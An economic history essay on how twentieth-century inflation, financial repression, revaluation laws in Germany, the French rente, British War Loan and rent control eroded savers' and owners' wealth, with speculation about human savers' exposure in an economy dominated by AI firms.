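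In the rich countries, real interest rates were negative in about half of the years from 1945 to 1980, but in less than a tenth of the years since the early 1980s. The average annual saving across the twelve countries ranged from about 1% to 5% of GDP. For the United States it was between 1% and 2.1%, or as much as 76% of a year's GDP over 36 years. Japan's capital levy raised a little over 10% of a year's GDP.

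Estimates of these savings depend on a guess about what lenders would have charged in 1950 if they had been free to choose. Acalin and Ball simulated American debt without pegged interest rates, surprise inflation or budget surpluses before interest payments. The debt fell from 106% of GDP in 1946 to 23% in 1974, but in their simulation it falls only to 74%. Of the 83-point fall, pegged rates and surprise inflation alone explain 28 points, and surpluses alone explain 17. Repression may have contributed more, because the simulation leaves out the caps on bank interest, which Acalin and Ball could not measure.

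Surprise inflation seems to have mattered less than the rules, at least until the 1970s. Reinhart and Sbrancia found that inflation was far above their estimate of what people expected in only 15% to 28% of liquidation years. Their test counts only large surprises, and estimates of what people expected seventy years ago are shaky. But a looser test gave a similar answer, and even a saver who foresaw inflation perfectly would lose if every legal investment paid less than inflation.

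Savers did escape the worst cases. The real interest rate on government debt averaged about −21% in Argentina and −2% in Britain, yet the two governments gained about the same share of GDP in a typical liquidation year. Argentines had stopped holding their government's debt, and by the early 1980s more than half of what the government owed was foreign debt, which it couldn't inflate away. A government that wants to keep taking wealth this way has a reason to take it slowly.

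Financial repression could do even more harm in an economy with fast-growing AI firms, and it wouldn't need inflation. Suppose prices are stable, AI firms earn 20% a year, and the law confines human pension funds to government bonds that pay 3%. After ten years, a pension fund has 1.34 times what it started with, and an AI firm that reinvests everything has 6.2 times. The pensioners have lost no purchasing power, but they have missed most of the growth, and the advice to buy index funds is useless to them because their pension funds can't hold shares. The law's sponsors could defend it as protecting pensions from risky investments.

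### Taxing interest that only keeps up with prices

Inflation does more damage when the tax office treats all interest as income. A saver who earns 12% interest while prices rise by 10% has a real gain of 1.8% before tax (1.12/1.10 = 1.018). A 30% tax on the interest takes 3.6 points and leaves 8.4%, which turns the real gain into a real loss of about 1.5% (1.084/1.10 = 0.985). Over twenty years at these rates, the saver pays income tax every year and loses about a quarter of the capital's real value.

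The tax takes 180% of the real gain, so it is confiscatory even though the statutory rate is 30%. Even at 2% inflation, a saver with the same real return before tax would lose about 62% of it. Beer, Griffiths and Klemm (2023) explain in *Tax Distortions from Inflation* that expected inflation would do little harm in an economy without taxes, since people would adjust prices and interest rates. It does a lot of harm once governments tax gains that only reflect higher prices. To earn the same real return after tax as with stable prices, the saver in the example would have to charge 16.3% interest instead of 12%.

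Borrowers can benefit from the same rule. Many tax systems let firms deduct all the interest they pay, including the part that only makes up for inflation. A firm that borrows at 12% and saves 30% of the interest in tax has a real borrowing cost of −1.5%. If the lenders are human savers and the borrowers are AI firms, the tax system transfers wealth from the savers to the firms.

Inflation also lowers the real threshold at which a tax starts, unless the law adjusts it. Beer and colleagues found that 131 of the 160 countries they had data for do not regularly adjust their income tax thresholds, and only nine have an explicit rule that ties them to inflation. If a wealth tax exempts the first million and the legislature leaves that figure alone, after fifty years of 3% inflation the exemption is worth 228,000 in today's money. A tax on the very rich can therefore reach quite ordinary savers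 without another vote.

### When only some prices rise

General inflation raises all prices together, so a pension that rises with the average price keeps its value. But if the price of heating or housing rises while the average stays flat, such a pension may not protect anyone from the increase.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AIs could make necessities unaffordable for people even while the economy as a whole produced more than ever. AIs would need land, energy and raw materials, as people do, and would outbid people for them if they could use them more profitably. Some goods would still be cheap, including entertainment in virtual worlds, so a pensioner might be able to afford films but not heating. The paper adds that firms might stop making some goods for humans as the human share of spending shrank.

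Higher productivity doesn't always make land more expensive. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy with one good that automation keeps making cheaper and another, such as land, in fixed supply. Rents rise only if people spend less in total on the cheap good. If its price falls to a tenth and people buy five times as much, they spend half as much on it and use some of the savings to bid up land. If they buy twenty times as much, they spend twice as much on it and rents fall. An AI with unlimited demand for computing might therefore leave land cheap for humans. But the cheap good in Song's model takes no land to make, while data centres need land and a great deal of power. The more computing AIs bought, the more they would compete with people for both.

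A consumer price index could hide this. It averages price changes, weighting each item by its share of total spending, so households that spend more count for more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Alternative approaches to CPI aggregation* (2001) describes this as "one dollar, one vote". Econbrowser's *Who's Consumer Price Index* (2021) cites an estimate that the household best represented by the American index in 1990 spent more than about 75% of households did. The weighting hardly matters at present, because rich and poor face fairly similar price rises. From 1987 to 1997, an index that gave every household equal weight came out almost the same.

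If AIs did most of the spending and the statistics office counted them as consumers, the price index could differ greatly from the cost of living for humans. Suppose necessities rise by 10% a year and computing falls by 3%. Humans spend 80% of their money on necessities and 20% on computing, AIs do the reverse, and AIs account for 95% of all spending. Necessities then have a weight of 23% in the index, and measured inflation is almost zero (0.23 × 10 − 0.77 × 3), while the cost of living for humans rises by 7.4% a year. A pension tied to this index doesn't rise, and if the spending shares stay the same, after ten years it buys 49% of what it did at the start. The central bank could still truthfully say that prices were stable. If computing fell by 10% a year instead, the index would fall by more than 5% a year, and a strictly indexed pension would fall with it.

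Giving each consumer equal weight in the price index wouldn't protect human pensioners if a trillion AI copies counted as consumers. Human pensions would need to be tied to an index based only on what humans buy.

### Who controls the index

Savers can protect themselves against general inflation by owning assets such as company shares or land instead of claims fixed in money. Firms' revenues tend to rise with prices, though share prices can do badly for years when inflation is high. Land keeps its real value better than money and also helps protect its owners against rising rents. In Song's model, each person's share of the available land services is an average of their share of other purchasing power and their share of land ownership. If the two count equally, humans with 1% of the purchasing power and half the land can afford to use about a quarter of the land, and they rent out the rest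 of what they own. If they own no land, they can afford to use only 0.5%. This is a strong argument for owning land, but a land tax would weaken it.

An indexed bond or pension rises with a published price index, so it protects its holder only as well as that index measures inflation. From 2007 Argentina's statistics office published inflation figures far below those of private economists, and holders of indexed bonds received less as a result. Britain, by contrast, has announced that from 2030 it will calculate the index behind its indexed government bonds by a method that usually gives lower inflation. The government refused to compensate bondholders, and pension funds lost a court challenge to the change. If the new method gives one percentage point less a year, a payment due 25 years later will be about 22% smaller. Statisticians had good reasons to think the old method was flawed, which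 is partly why the change was hard to oppose.

A bond contract could name its own basket of food, heating and rent, so that officials could not change the weights. Somebody would still have to collect the prices, and a good no longer sold would have no price to collect. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, favour a basic income that rises with capital income rather than with prices. This would give people a share of growth as well as protection from general inflation. It would still depend on a government to measure capital income and to keep paying.

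### Who would hold the fixed claims

*Give AIs a stake in the future*, an essay on Patel's website, argues that human wealth will survive only if AIs are committed to the existing system of laws, contracts and property, and that they most likely will be if the system serves their own interests. Inflation is a good test of this, because it harms all creditors alike. If AIs owned most of the bonds, they would lose far more from a burst of inflation than human pensioners, and would probably use their influence to prevent it.

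AIs may start out as borrowers, however. Young firms that grow fast often borrow to build, and people with savings lend to them through banks and pension funds. AI firms in this position would gain from surprise inflation. They would have some reason not to push for it, because lenders who had lost once would charge more the next time, but financial repression removes that reason by capping the interest lenders can charge. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi expects AIs with property rights to end up with all the capital even if everyone respects human property. If so, AIs would eventually become the main lenders too, and human savers would be most exposed to inflation before then.

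Even AI lenders might not hold the same kinds of claims as humans. They could lend for a day at a time, reprice their contracts every hour or ask for repayment in kilowatt-hours. Humans might then be almost the only owners of thirty-year bonds and fixed pensions, and AIs would lose little if inflation made these worthless. Human savers would be safer if AIs owned large amounts of the same bonds on the same terms, because a government could not then inflate away one group's claims without inflating away the other's. Shared ownership would not help with the choice of price index, because an AI lender that spends most of its income on computing has no reason to object when the index gives little weight to food and rent.

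## What bondholders and rentiers lost in the twentieth century

In 1914 a careful European family that did not run a business usually kept its savings in government bonds and mortgages, which paid a fixed sum every year. By 1950 families in Germany and France had lost most or nearly all of these savings, and by 1975 holders of Britain's long-term bonds had too. Their names stayed on the bond registers, and most of them could vote for at least part of the period. In Germany they formed parties to get their money back.

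### A century of safe bonds

These savers had good reason to trust bonds. Keynes (1923), in *A Tract on Monetary Reform*, traced the record of Consols, British government bonds with no repayment date, from the battle of Waterloo onwards. He set 1914 at 100:

| Year | Purchasing power of the income, after tax | Market price | Purchasing power of the market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1815 | 59 | 92 | 56 |
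| 1896 | 145 | 150 | 208 |
| 1914 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1920 | 26 | 64 | 22 |
| 1922 | 50 | 76 | 47 |

The income column does not include a cut in the interest rate from 3% to 2.5%. Even with that cut, the income before tax bought about 37% more in 1914 than in 1815. A holder who had spent all the income still owned a bond worth 79% more in real terms.

In the nineteenth century, prices barely moved over the long run, and falling interest rates made old bonds more valuable. Politics also favored bondholders. Britain came out of the Napoleonic Wars with a debt of about twice its national income. Parliament, which property owners elected, paid the interest for decades, largely from taxes on everyday goods, and most of the people who bought those goods had no vote.

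The First World War reversed these gains. By Keynes's figures, higher prices cut the income's purchasing power by 38% between 1914 and 1922, and higher income tax took about a fifth of what was left. Rising interest rates also cut the bond's market price by 24%. In real terms, a holder who sold in 1922 got less than half of the 1914 value. Keynes put investors' losses at about half in England, seven-eighths in France, eleven-twelfths in Italy and virtually everything in Germany.

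Some bondholders had little choice of investment. English law confined trustees, who look after other people's money, to real estate and claims to fixed sums of money. German law restricted trustees similarly until 1923, by which time their money claims were worthless.

### Germany: a mark equals a mark

A German widow might have lent 10,000 marks on a farm mortgage before the First World War and put another 10,000 into war loan in 1916. The Reich, the German central government, sold about 98 billion marks of war loan and expected to make its defeated enemies pay for it. After Germany lost, the Reich covered its deficits by printing money. Wholesale prices reached 15 times their 1913 level in 1920 and 342 times in 1922. The price of a dollar rose from 4.2 marks to 4.2 trillion, according to *The Debt-Inflation Channel of the German Hyperinflation* (Brunnermeier, Correia and colleagues, 2023).

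In November 1923 the government introduced a new mark worth a trillion old ones. The widow's 20,000 marks were now worth two millionths of a new pfennig (a hundredth of a mark), and the Reich's war debt of 154 billion marks was worth 15 pfennigs.

The courts had long held that a mark equals a mark. The law made banknotes legal tender, so creditors had to accept them at face value. A farmer who had borrowed 10,000 marks from a widow when they were worth their face value in gold could therefore repay her with 10,000 paper marks.

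Lenders raised their rates, but too late. In the autumn of 1922 the central bank still charged 8% a year, while the safest borrowers paid 22% in the market. Open-market interest reached 100% a month during the final collapse, but Keynes wrote that even then "the bold borrower was still making money".

Inflation freed farmers and house owners of their mortgages. Using company accounts, Brunnermeier and colleagues found that firms' debts and interest costs fell significantly, and that bankruptcies became rarer as inflation rose. The Reich gained both as a debtor and by printing money, which Keynes estimated was bringing in £75–100 million a year by mid-1922. Foreigners who had bought marks hoping the currency would recover paid a substantial part of that.

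Keynes thought it too cynical to suppose that governments, apart perhaps from Russia's, depreciated their currencies on purpose. James, however, argues in *Hyperinflation after the First World War in Central Europe* that the inflating countries sought to redistribute wealth both at home and at foreigners' expense. Bondholders lost the same amount in either case, but a government that drifts into inflation is probably easier to stop than one that chooses it.

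### The supreme court and the revaluation laws

On 28 November 1923, thirteen days after the new currency appeared, the Reichsgericht, Germany's supreme civil court, abandoned the rule that debts could be repaid at face value in depreciated marks. The case, *RGZ 107, 78* (1923), concerned a pre-war mortgage of 13,000 marks on land in the former colony of South-West Africa. The landowner had paid 18,980 marks in 1920 to cover the loan and overdue interest, and wanted the mortgage struck off the land register. Living costs had risen tenfold by then, so the payment was worth about 1,900 pre-war marks. Two lower courts had ruled for the landowner.

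The Reichsgericht sent the case back. Section 242 of the civil code required debtors to perform their obligations in good faith, and the judges ruled that this duty overrode the currency law where the two conflicted. They reasoned that the legislators who made banknotes legal tender had assumed paper would be worth as much as gold and had not foreseen such a collapse. They also noted that the borrower normally still had the land, whose price in paper marks had soared.

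They refused to set a percentage. A court would have to weigh the rise in the land's value, the debtor's means, the taxes on the land and any rent lost through tenant protection, so different creditors could get back different amounts.

The government had decided against any revaluation on 12 November, according to Artaud's 1990 review of Michael Hughes's *Paying for the German Inflation*. The state was a very large debtor and owed reparations to the victors. It expected industrialists to lead the recovery, and most of them were in debt too. But judges threatened to strike down any law that banned or limited revaluation, and the cardinal of Munich preached that plundering creditors broke the commandment against stealing. In February 1924 the government gave way and restored 15% of the value of mortgages. It stopped paying interest or principal on public debt "at least, until all reparation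 payments have been made", as Time's *No Internal Debt* reported.

A law of July 1925 raised the figure for mortgages to 25% of their gold value. It covered mortgages that borrowers had paid off since June 1922, but creditors who had accepted paper money before then generally got nothing more. Borrowers did not have to repay the principal until 1932.

Holders of public bonds did much worse. Under the companion law, which Schultzenstein (1929) reprints in *Anleiherecht, Reichsschuldenwesen, Reichsschuldbuch*, they exchanged every 1,000 marks of old bonds for a new bond of 25 marks, or 2.5%. Old holders, who had bought before 1 July 1920 and never sold, also received a right to take part in a draw. The draw ran for thirty years from 1926, and every right would come up eventually. When it did, its holder received five times the new bond's face value, or 12.5% of the original sum, plus 4.5% interest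 for each year of waiting. Later buyers, many of whom had paid almost nothing for their bonds, had no such right and no date for repayment. Under a concession that Schultzenstein also reprints, holders whom the law had compelled to buy safe investments could count as old holders even if they had bought as late as June 1923, but only for up to twice the gold value of what they had paid.

The widow was entitled to 2,500 marks on her mortgage and 1,250 on her war loan, or just under 19% of her savings. Living costs in 1925 were about 40% higher than before the war, so the money would have bought about 13% of what her original 20,000 marks could. She also had to wait. If her number was drawn after fifteen years, the war loan would pay 2,094 marks including interest, but at a market interest rate of 8%, that payment was worth only about 660 marks in 1926. The state made some exceptions for people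 who might not live to collect, including an offer to buy the rights of poorer holders aged 65 or over for the full 12.5%.

### What the savers' votes achieved

German savers had organised by 1922. In five southern branches of the Savers' Association, 29% of members were pensioners, 20% were civil servants and 15%, mostly widows and unemployed women, had no occupation (Jones 1979, *Inflation, Revaluation, and the Crisis of Middle-Class Politics*). Fewer than 3% were workers. German women had been able to vote since 1919, so nearly all these members could vote.

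In the two elections of 1924, several parties competed for the votes of savers hurt by inflation. The conservative German National People's Party promised a generous revaluation and won many of them over from the liberal parties, but it then entered the government and accepted the 25% revaluation law. The savers tried to force a referendum in 1926, but the interior ministry refused, arguing that the constitution barred popular votes on budget matters. In 1928 the savers' own party won 1.6% of the vote and two of the 491 seats, according to the website Electoral History.

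The revaluation was large, despite this apparent failure. Artaud reports that it transferred about 16 billion marks to creditors, or roughly 30% of a year's national product, even though industry and agriculture were both in debt and well organised. The savers' votes seem to have had the most influence while several big parties wanted them. The courts had acted before either election, and the judges were creditors themselves. A court staffed by AIs with no money in mortgages or bonds would lack that reason to sympathise with creditors.

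Hughes argues that embittered savers later backed the Nazis in the hope of recovering everything, but in 1938 the regime banned the national creditors' association and seized its funds. In *Debunking the idea that interwar hyperinflation in Germany led to the rise...*, Galofré-Vilà (2021) compared prices and votes in over 500 cities across seven elections and found that worse inflation was linked to votes for the savers' party but not to Nazi success. This is good evidence against the usual story, though hyperinflation ruined savers in every city, and a comparison between cities can't detect an effect that was the same everywhere.

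### France: the rente

French savers favoured the *rente*, a perpetual government bond that typically paid 3%. A retired shopkeeper who held 100,000 francs of it in 1914 received 3,000 francs a year, about twice a labourer's wage.

France paid for the First World War mainly by borrowing, and by the end of 1922 the state owed its own citizens more than 250 billion francs. Keynes calculated that interest would soon cost nearly 18 billion francs a year, out of normal revenue of about 23 billion, while other ordinary spending needed at least 12 billion. He predicted that the franc would fall until the rentiers' claims shrank to a share of national income that taxpayers would tolerate. He thought that at 100 francs to the pound, the government could balance its ordinary budget with little extra taxation in real terms.

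The pound cost 25 francs before the First World War and about 240 at the worst of the currency panic in July 1926. Raymond Poincaré's new government brought it down to 124 and fixed it there by law in June 1928. This made a franc worth 59 milligrams of gold, about a fifth of the prewar 290. Poincaré had wanted to raise the franc further for the bondholders' sake, but Émile Moreau, the governor of the Bank of France, persuaded him to stop.

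Savers who held short-term government bills were in a stronger position than the shopkeeper, whose bond never fell due, because they could refuse to renew their bills. Many did so in 1925 and 1926, which helped to bring down several governments. In August 1926 parliament amended the constitution to reserve certain revenues, including the profits of the tobacco monopoly, for paying off debt. This protected the number of francs the state would pay, but not their purchasing power.

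He still received 3,000 francs every year. By 1928 prices were five to six times their 1914 level, so this income bought what about 550 francs had bought before the war. Falling prices restored a little of its purchasing power in the early 1930s, but in 1935 Pierre Laval's government cut most state payments, including interest on the rente, by 10%. France then paid for the German occupation largely by creating money, and inflation worsened after the liberation. To stop it, the economics minister, Pierre Mendès France, wanted to freeze part of the public's cash and bank deposits. Charles de Gaulle sided with the finance minister, who opposed the plan, and Mendès France resigned in April 1945.

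By 1950 French prices were about a hundred times their 1914 level, and the shopkeeper's income bought what 30 francs had once bought. The state, its taxpayers, and indebted farmers and firms had gained. The shopkeeper could vote throughout, but a widow living on the same bonds could not until 1945. France passed no revaluation law like Germany's. A minimum income for the elderly, introduced in 1956, helped the poorest of the old savers but took no account of what they had lent. People who lent to the state after the war could get better terms, as in 1952, when the government tied the repayment of a large new loan to the price of gold.

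### Britain: War Loan

In 1932 the British government openly cut its bondholders' income, and most of them agreed to it. It had borrowed about £2 billion at 5% during the First World War. The contract let it repay the loan at any time from 1929 and required repayment by 1947. On 30 June 1932, with the Bank of England's lending rate down to 2%, the chancellor, Neville Chamberlain, offered holders either cash at face value or a new War Loan at 3.5%. Those who accepted the new loan quickly would get a bonus of £1 per £100. The Treasury held back competing bond issues, newspapers presented acceptance as a patriotic duty, and holders of about 92% of the loan took the new bonds.

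The British government's cut in War Loan interest in 1932 is hard to call expropriation. The government used a right that had been in the contract from the start, and bondholders could not have earned 5% on any other safe loan that year. Yearly interest on £1,000 of War Loan fell from £50 to £35, but British prices had fallen by more than 40% since 1920, so £35 bought about a fifth more than £50 had bought then.

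She did give up a repayment deadline, which mattered later. Under the old contract, the government had to return her £1,000 by 1947. It could repay the new loan in any year from 1952, but it never had to.

In 1946, £1,000 of War Loan, a perpetual British government bond, sold for slightly more than its face value and paid £35 a year. By 1975 prices had risen about fivefold, so a bondholder's £35 bought what £7 had bought in 1946. Her capital lost even more of its value. A perpetual bond's price is its yearly interest divided by the return that buyers demand, and in 1975 buyers who feared further inflation demanded about 15%. Her bond was therefore worth about £233 (35/0.15), or £47 in 1946 money, a real loss of about 95%. Higher prices alone would have reduced its real value by 80%, and the rise in interest rates removed more than three-quarters of the remainder. Income tax also took about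 a third of each year's interest, even at the basic rate.

A bondholder would have done better with shares, but they were not safe either. In January 1975 the main index of British industrial shares was at about the same level as in early 1947, before adjusting for inflation. Dividends had grown a great deal since then, and the index doubled within months. But a retired person who had to sell shares that January would still have lost most of the shares' real value.

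The gains went to taxpayers and people with mortgages. Government debt fell from about two and a half times GDP in 1946 to about half of GDP in the mid-1970s, helped by economic growth, budget surpluses and the financial repression that Reinhart and Sbrancia measured. Bondholders had the same vote as everyone else, and many were better off than average, but no major party offered to compensate them, perhaps because so many voters, as borrowers or taxpayers, had gained from the same inflation.

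New savers got some protection from inflation. In 1975 the government began to sell pensioners savings certificates whose value rose with prices, up to £500 per person, and in 1981 it issued its first inflation-linked bonds, initially for pension funds. The Treasury repaid War Loan at face value in 2015, when prices were more than sixty times their 1932 level.

### Inflation, war damage and bad investments

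When inflation wipes out a domestic government bond, taxpayers gain what the holder loses, so the country as a whole is no poorer, as it would be after war damage. In *Capital Is Back* (2014), the economists Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman estimate what caused the fall in national wealth relative to national income between 1910 and 1950. War destruction explains about a quarter of the fall in France and Germany, and only about 4% in Britain. The rest came in roughly equal parts from low saving and from falls in the real value of assets, including foreign investments. French savers, for example, had lent heavily to Russia before Lenin cancelled its debts.

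Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014) estimates that private wealth in France and Britain was worth six or seven years of national income in 1910, two or three around 1950, and five or six by 2010. Income from capital fell from 35–40% of national income in the nineteenth century to 20–25% in the middle of the twentieth, then recovered to 25–30%. The top 1%'s share of French income fell from about 20% before 1914 to under 10% after 1945, almost entirely because the rich received less income from capital.

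The partial recovery did little for the families who had lost their bonds. Much of the new wealth was housing, and many of its owners had bought with mortgages that inflation then made easier to repay. A rentier in 1914 could have correctly predicted that capital would still earn good returns a century later and yet died poor because his own capital was in rentes.

### People who lent to foreign governments

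Investors who lent to foreign governments in pounds or dollars did surprisingly well, despite two world wars. Between 1815 and 2016, an investor who held all such bonds traded in London and New York would have earned an average of 6.9% a year after inflation and defaults, about four percentage points more than on British or American government bonds. *Sovereign Bonds since Waterloo* (Meyer, Reinhart and Trebesch, 2019) bases these figures on 266,000 monthly prices for 1,552 bonds issued by 91 countries.

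They also measured what creditors lost in 313 debt restructurings, in which a government that can't pay replaces its old debts with new ones on worse terms for creditors. The loss, known as a haircut, is the percentage by which the present value of the new payments falls short of that of the old ones. The average haircut was 44% and the median was 39%. On average, creditors recovered their pre-crisis investment within five years of the default. Complete cancellation was rare and usually followed a revolution, as in Russia, China and Cuba. The creditors of Austria-Hungary, which broke up in 1918, settled in the 1970s for a loss of 98%.

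High interest made up for these losses. If a bond pays four percentage points a year more than a safe one, and the holder reinvests the difference, the extra interest offsets a 44% haircut in about fifteen years.

An ordinary saver could easily have earned less than 6.9%. That figure is an average of yearly returns on a portfolio spread across many countries, and few families owned such a portfolio. Meyer and colleagues compare it with a 1989 study by Peter Lindert and Peter Morton, which covered ten countries and found that investors who held their bonds to the end earned only 2.5% a year after inflation. Including Russia, Turkey, and company and city bonds lowered that result.

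The study also leaves out debts in the borrower's own currency, such as German war loan and the French rente. Foreign creditors held claims in money that the borrower couldn't print, so a government that wanted to pay them less had to default openly and then negotiate with organised bondholders, whose market it often wanted to borrow from again. In 2016 Argentina sold new bonds abroad months after settling its seventh default. German bonds before 1914 were significantly cheaper than British or French ones, according to 1914-1918-online's *War Finance (Germany)*, so their buyers had also received some reward for risk, though no ordinary difference in price could have made up for losing everything.

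### Human owners as rentiers

Keynes believed that money had lost value throughout history because governments needed revenue and debtors had more political influence than creditors. He thought some reduction in old claims was necessary. If they grew unchecked for generations, he wrote, "half the population would be no better than slaves to the other half". He also thought working people would never agree to hand over more than a certain share of what they produced. He preferred a capital levy to inflation because a levy could take more from large fortunes, while inflation ruined small savers and often enriched business owners.

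Keynes's argument could become dangerous for humans who live on what they own. If AIs did the work and humans held the old claims, anyone who wanted to reduce those claims could repeat it almost word for word. The argument's moral force would depend on whether the payments harmed the AIs' interests. Keynes was worried about people who had to work for a living, and a machine that loses nothing by paying dividends is in a different position. But a legislature might not draw that distinction, especially if AIs elected it.

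The winners in all three countries were other humans, often relatives of the losers. Keynes noted that English investors overlapped "socially and by the ties of family" with the businessmen who had profited. A German family that lost its war bonds might have paid off its mortgage with worthless marks, and even the French shopkeeper gained something as a taxpayer when the state's debt shrank. If AI firms were the main borrowers, human savers would share in the borrowers' gains only by owning the firms or taxing them.

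Many of the losers could also still work. Artaud reports that a large part of Germany's creditors regained a good position through their education and connections, and that by the late 1920s Germans were saving and investing at least as much as before the war. Widows and retired shopkeepers could not recover this way, and humans in a fully automated economy would be more like them than like a forty-year-old civil servant.

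Human savers might copy those who lent to foreign governments by accepting only claims payable in something the borrower can't create at will. That would help against inflation but do less to prevent default. Foreign creditors recovered much of their money from governments that hoped to borrow again, but AI firms that could finance themselves from their own profits would have little reason to care whether humans lent to them again.

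## Regulation that removes value but leaves title

Land and buildings usually protect their owners from inflation, but a rent freeze takes that protection away. The owner then receives a fixed income, like a bondholder, but also has to pay for repairs, which get more expensive every year.

Governments can also let an owner keep title but remove nearly all of the property's value by banning its most valuable use, giving other people a right to enter it, or requiring a permit that the owner can't get. American lawyers call such a restriction a regulatory taking if it is so severe that the law treats it as a taking of the property.

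### Thirty years of frozen rent

Suppose a building brings in 80 a year in rent and costs 30 a year in upkeep. The owner keeps 50, so a buyer who wants a real return of 5% will pay 1,000 for the building. Prices and upkeep then rise by 5% a year, while the law holds the rent at 80.

| Year | Rent | Upkeep | Left for the owner | The same in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 80 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
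| 10 | 80 | 49 | 31 | 19 |
| 20 | 80 | 79.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 30 | 80 | 130 | −50 | −11 |

From the 21st year, the owner loses money by maintaining the building, and many owners would stop doing so. By the 30th year, the market rent would be 346, so the tenant would pay less than a quarter of it.

Any single year of the freeze looks mild. The first costs the owner 4, or only 0.4% of the building's value, because the rent would otherwise have risen to 84. But buyers also consider the later years. If they are sure that market rents will return after thirty years, the building sells for about 509 on the day the government announces the freeze. If they expect the freeze to last for ever, and the owner can abandon the building once it starts losing money, it sells for about 296. If the law also forbids abandoning it, the owner will eventually have to pay somebody to take it.

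### Paris and St. Paul

Rent control and inflation left Paris landlords owning their old flats but earning little from them. The French government let many tenants defer their rent in August 1914, and later governments kept controls on old flats through two wars and high inflation. Before 1914, working families commonly spent more than a tenth of their budget on rent. *No Vacancies*, a 1948 essay by the French writer Bertrand de Jouvenel, cites official surveys showing that rent had dropped to 1.4% of wage earners' spending. A worker's monthly rent was about a dollar, the price of seven packs of the cheapest cigarettes. The real rent of an old flat had fallen by roughly nine-tenths.

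De Jouvenel opposed rent control, but the budget figures came from government surveys and a trade union. A law of September 1948 let rents on old flats rise in steps and freed new buildings from control. Families who still owned their buildings in the 1960s had recovered much of what they had lost, which holders of the rente never did. Keeping the title is worth something because a later government may lift the rule, but that did not help a widow who had to sell in 1947, before the reform.

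A transfer that takes decades is hard to measure, but property prices react to a new rule within months. In November 2021 voters in St. Paul, Minnesota, capped rent increases at 3% a year. With 5% inflation, such a cap halves the real rent in 36 years. Ahern and Giacoletti (2024), in *The Redistribution of Housing Wealth Caused by Rent Control*, compared property sales in the city with sales in adjacent areas before and after the vote, using nearly 170,000 transactions from January 2018 to July 2022. Over nine months, values in St. Paul fell by 4.4% to 5.8% relative to those nearby. Apartment buildings with at least eight units lost more than 13%. The method assumes that prices on both sides of the city line would otherwise have moved together, as they had before the vote. The first version of the study, *Robbing Peter to Pay Paul?*, estimated a larger fall of 6% to 7%, or $1.6 billion.

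Owner-occupiers, who collect no rent, bore the largest part of the total loss. Small landlords with incomes below $90,000 lost 4.1% of their property's value, and large landlords of multi-unit buildings lost 4.6%. Ahern and Giacoletti infer the renters' gains from the landlords' losses. These gains came to about $15,600 for renters earning more than $90,000 and $2,700 for those earning less than $22,500. One of the two economists disclosed that he owns rent-controlled property in California, and the other disclosed that he is a tenant.

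St. Paul's council began to exempt new buildings from rent control in 2022, after developers pulled back. A city that needs private builders has a reason to treat owners tolerably well. Owners of existing buildings have less leverage because they can't move them.

### Four American cases

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Before 1922, courts applied this requirement mostly to seizures and physical invasions. In *Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon* (1922), a coal company had sold the surface of some land but kept the right to mine underneath. Pennsylvania then banned mining that made houses sink. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a regulation becomes a taking if it "goes too far", and the court found that this ban did because it made mining the coal commercially impracticable. The company got back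 the right to mine but received no money.

In 1968 the owners of Grand Central Terminal in New York leased the space above the station to a developer who wanted to build an office tower of more than fifty storeys. The developer promised them $1 million a year during construction and at least $3 million a year afterwards. The city, which had declared the station a landmark, refused permission. In *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled six to three that the city owed the owners no compensation.

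Courts still use the three factors from that ruling: the economic impact on the owner, how far the rule upsets "distinct investment-backed expectations", and the character of the government's action. A physical invasion is more likely to count as a taking than a public programme that adjusts "the benefits and burdens of economic life". Courts must also consider the property as a whole, so Penn Central could not claim that the city had taken all of its airspace. The company had conceded that the station could still earn a reasonable return, and it could transfer some of its building rights to nearby sites.

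The Supreme Court noted that it had upheld rules that reduced the value of land by 75% and 87.5%. The owner of the rent-frozen building loses about 70% of its value even if buyers expect the freeze to last for ever, and so would probably get no compensation.

David Lucas paid $975,000 in 1986 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, and two years later the state banned permanent homes on them. A trial court found that the ban had made the lots worthless and awarded him about $1.23 million, but the state's supreme court reversed the award. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that a government must pay if a rule removes all economically beneficial use of land, unless older principles of property or nuisance law had already forbidden that use. South Carolina settled for nearly $1.6 million, including interest and legal costs, and then sold the lots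 for building.

The majority in *Lucas* accepted that an owner who lost 95% of a property's value might receive no compensation, while one who lost all of it would recover in full. A legislature that doesn't want to pay therefore has good reason to leave the property some value.

Physical access is different because even a little can be a taking. California let union organisers onto farms to talk to workers for "three hours a day, 120 days a year", or about 4% of the hours in a year (*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid*, quoted by the blog inversecondemnation, 2021). The court ruled by six votes to three that this was automatically a taking, without weighing the three factors. The growers had lost the right to keep people out but little of their land's value, and they had asked for an injunction rather than money. Howe, in *Court holds that regulation guaranteeing union access*, reports a large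 exception for inspections, which a government may still require as a condition of permits and licences.

Landlords have tried to use *Cedar Point* against rent control, mostly without success. Courts have usually answered that the landlord invited the tenant in.

### Rulings of 2025 and 2026

The Shands family of Florida won under *Lucas* in 2025. They owned an island of just under eight acres, and the city of Marathon changed its limit from one home per acre to one per ten acres, so they could not build a home there. According to Pacific Legal Foundation's *Victory after two decades*, published by the family's lawyers, a hearing officer recommended that the city allow one house or buy the island for $3 million, and the city council rejected both options by three votes to two. The city argued that the family could sell to a developer, who could give the land to the city in return for a better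 place in the queue for building permits elsewhere. The appeal court held that the rule was still a taking despite this possibility, inversecondemnation (2025) reports. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the city's appeal in June 2026, according to Law360's *High Court Won't Hear Florida Takings Case*. The lawsuit began in 2007, and in an economy that doubled every few years, a family that waited that long for compensation would miss most of the growth.

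In 2026, the Supreme Court ruled on compensation in *Pung v. Isabella County*. A Michigan county had auctioned a house over an unpaid tax bill of about $2,200. The house sold for about $76,000, although the county had assessed it at about $194,000. The court held that the owner's compensation depends on the price at a fair public auction, not on the house's market value (Mayer Brown, 2026). The owner therefore bears the loss if few people bid. Under this rule, human owners who owe tax could lose heavily if the only bidders were a couple of AI firms.

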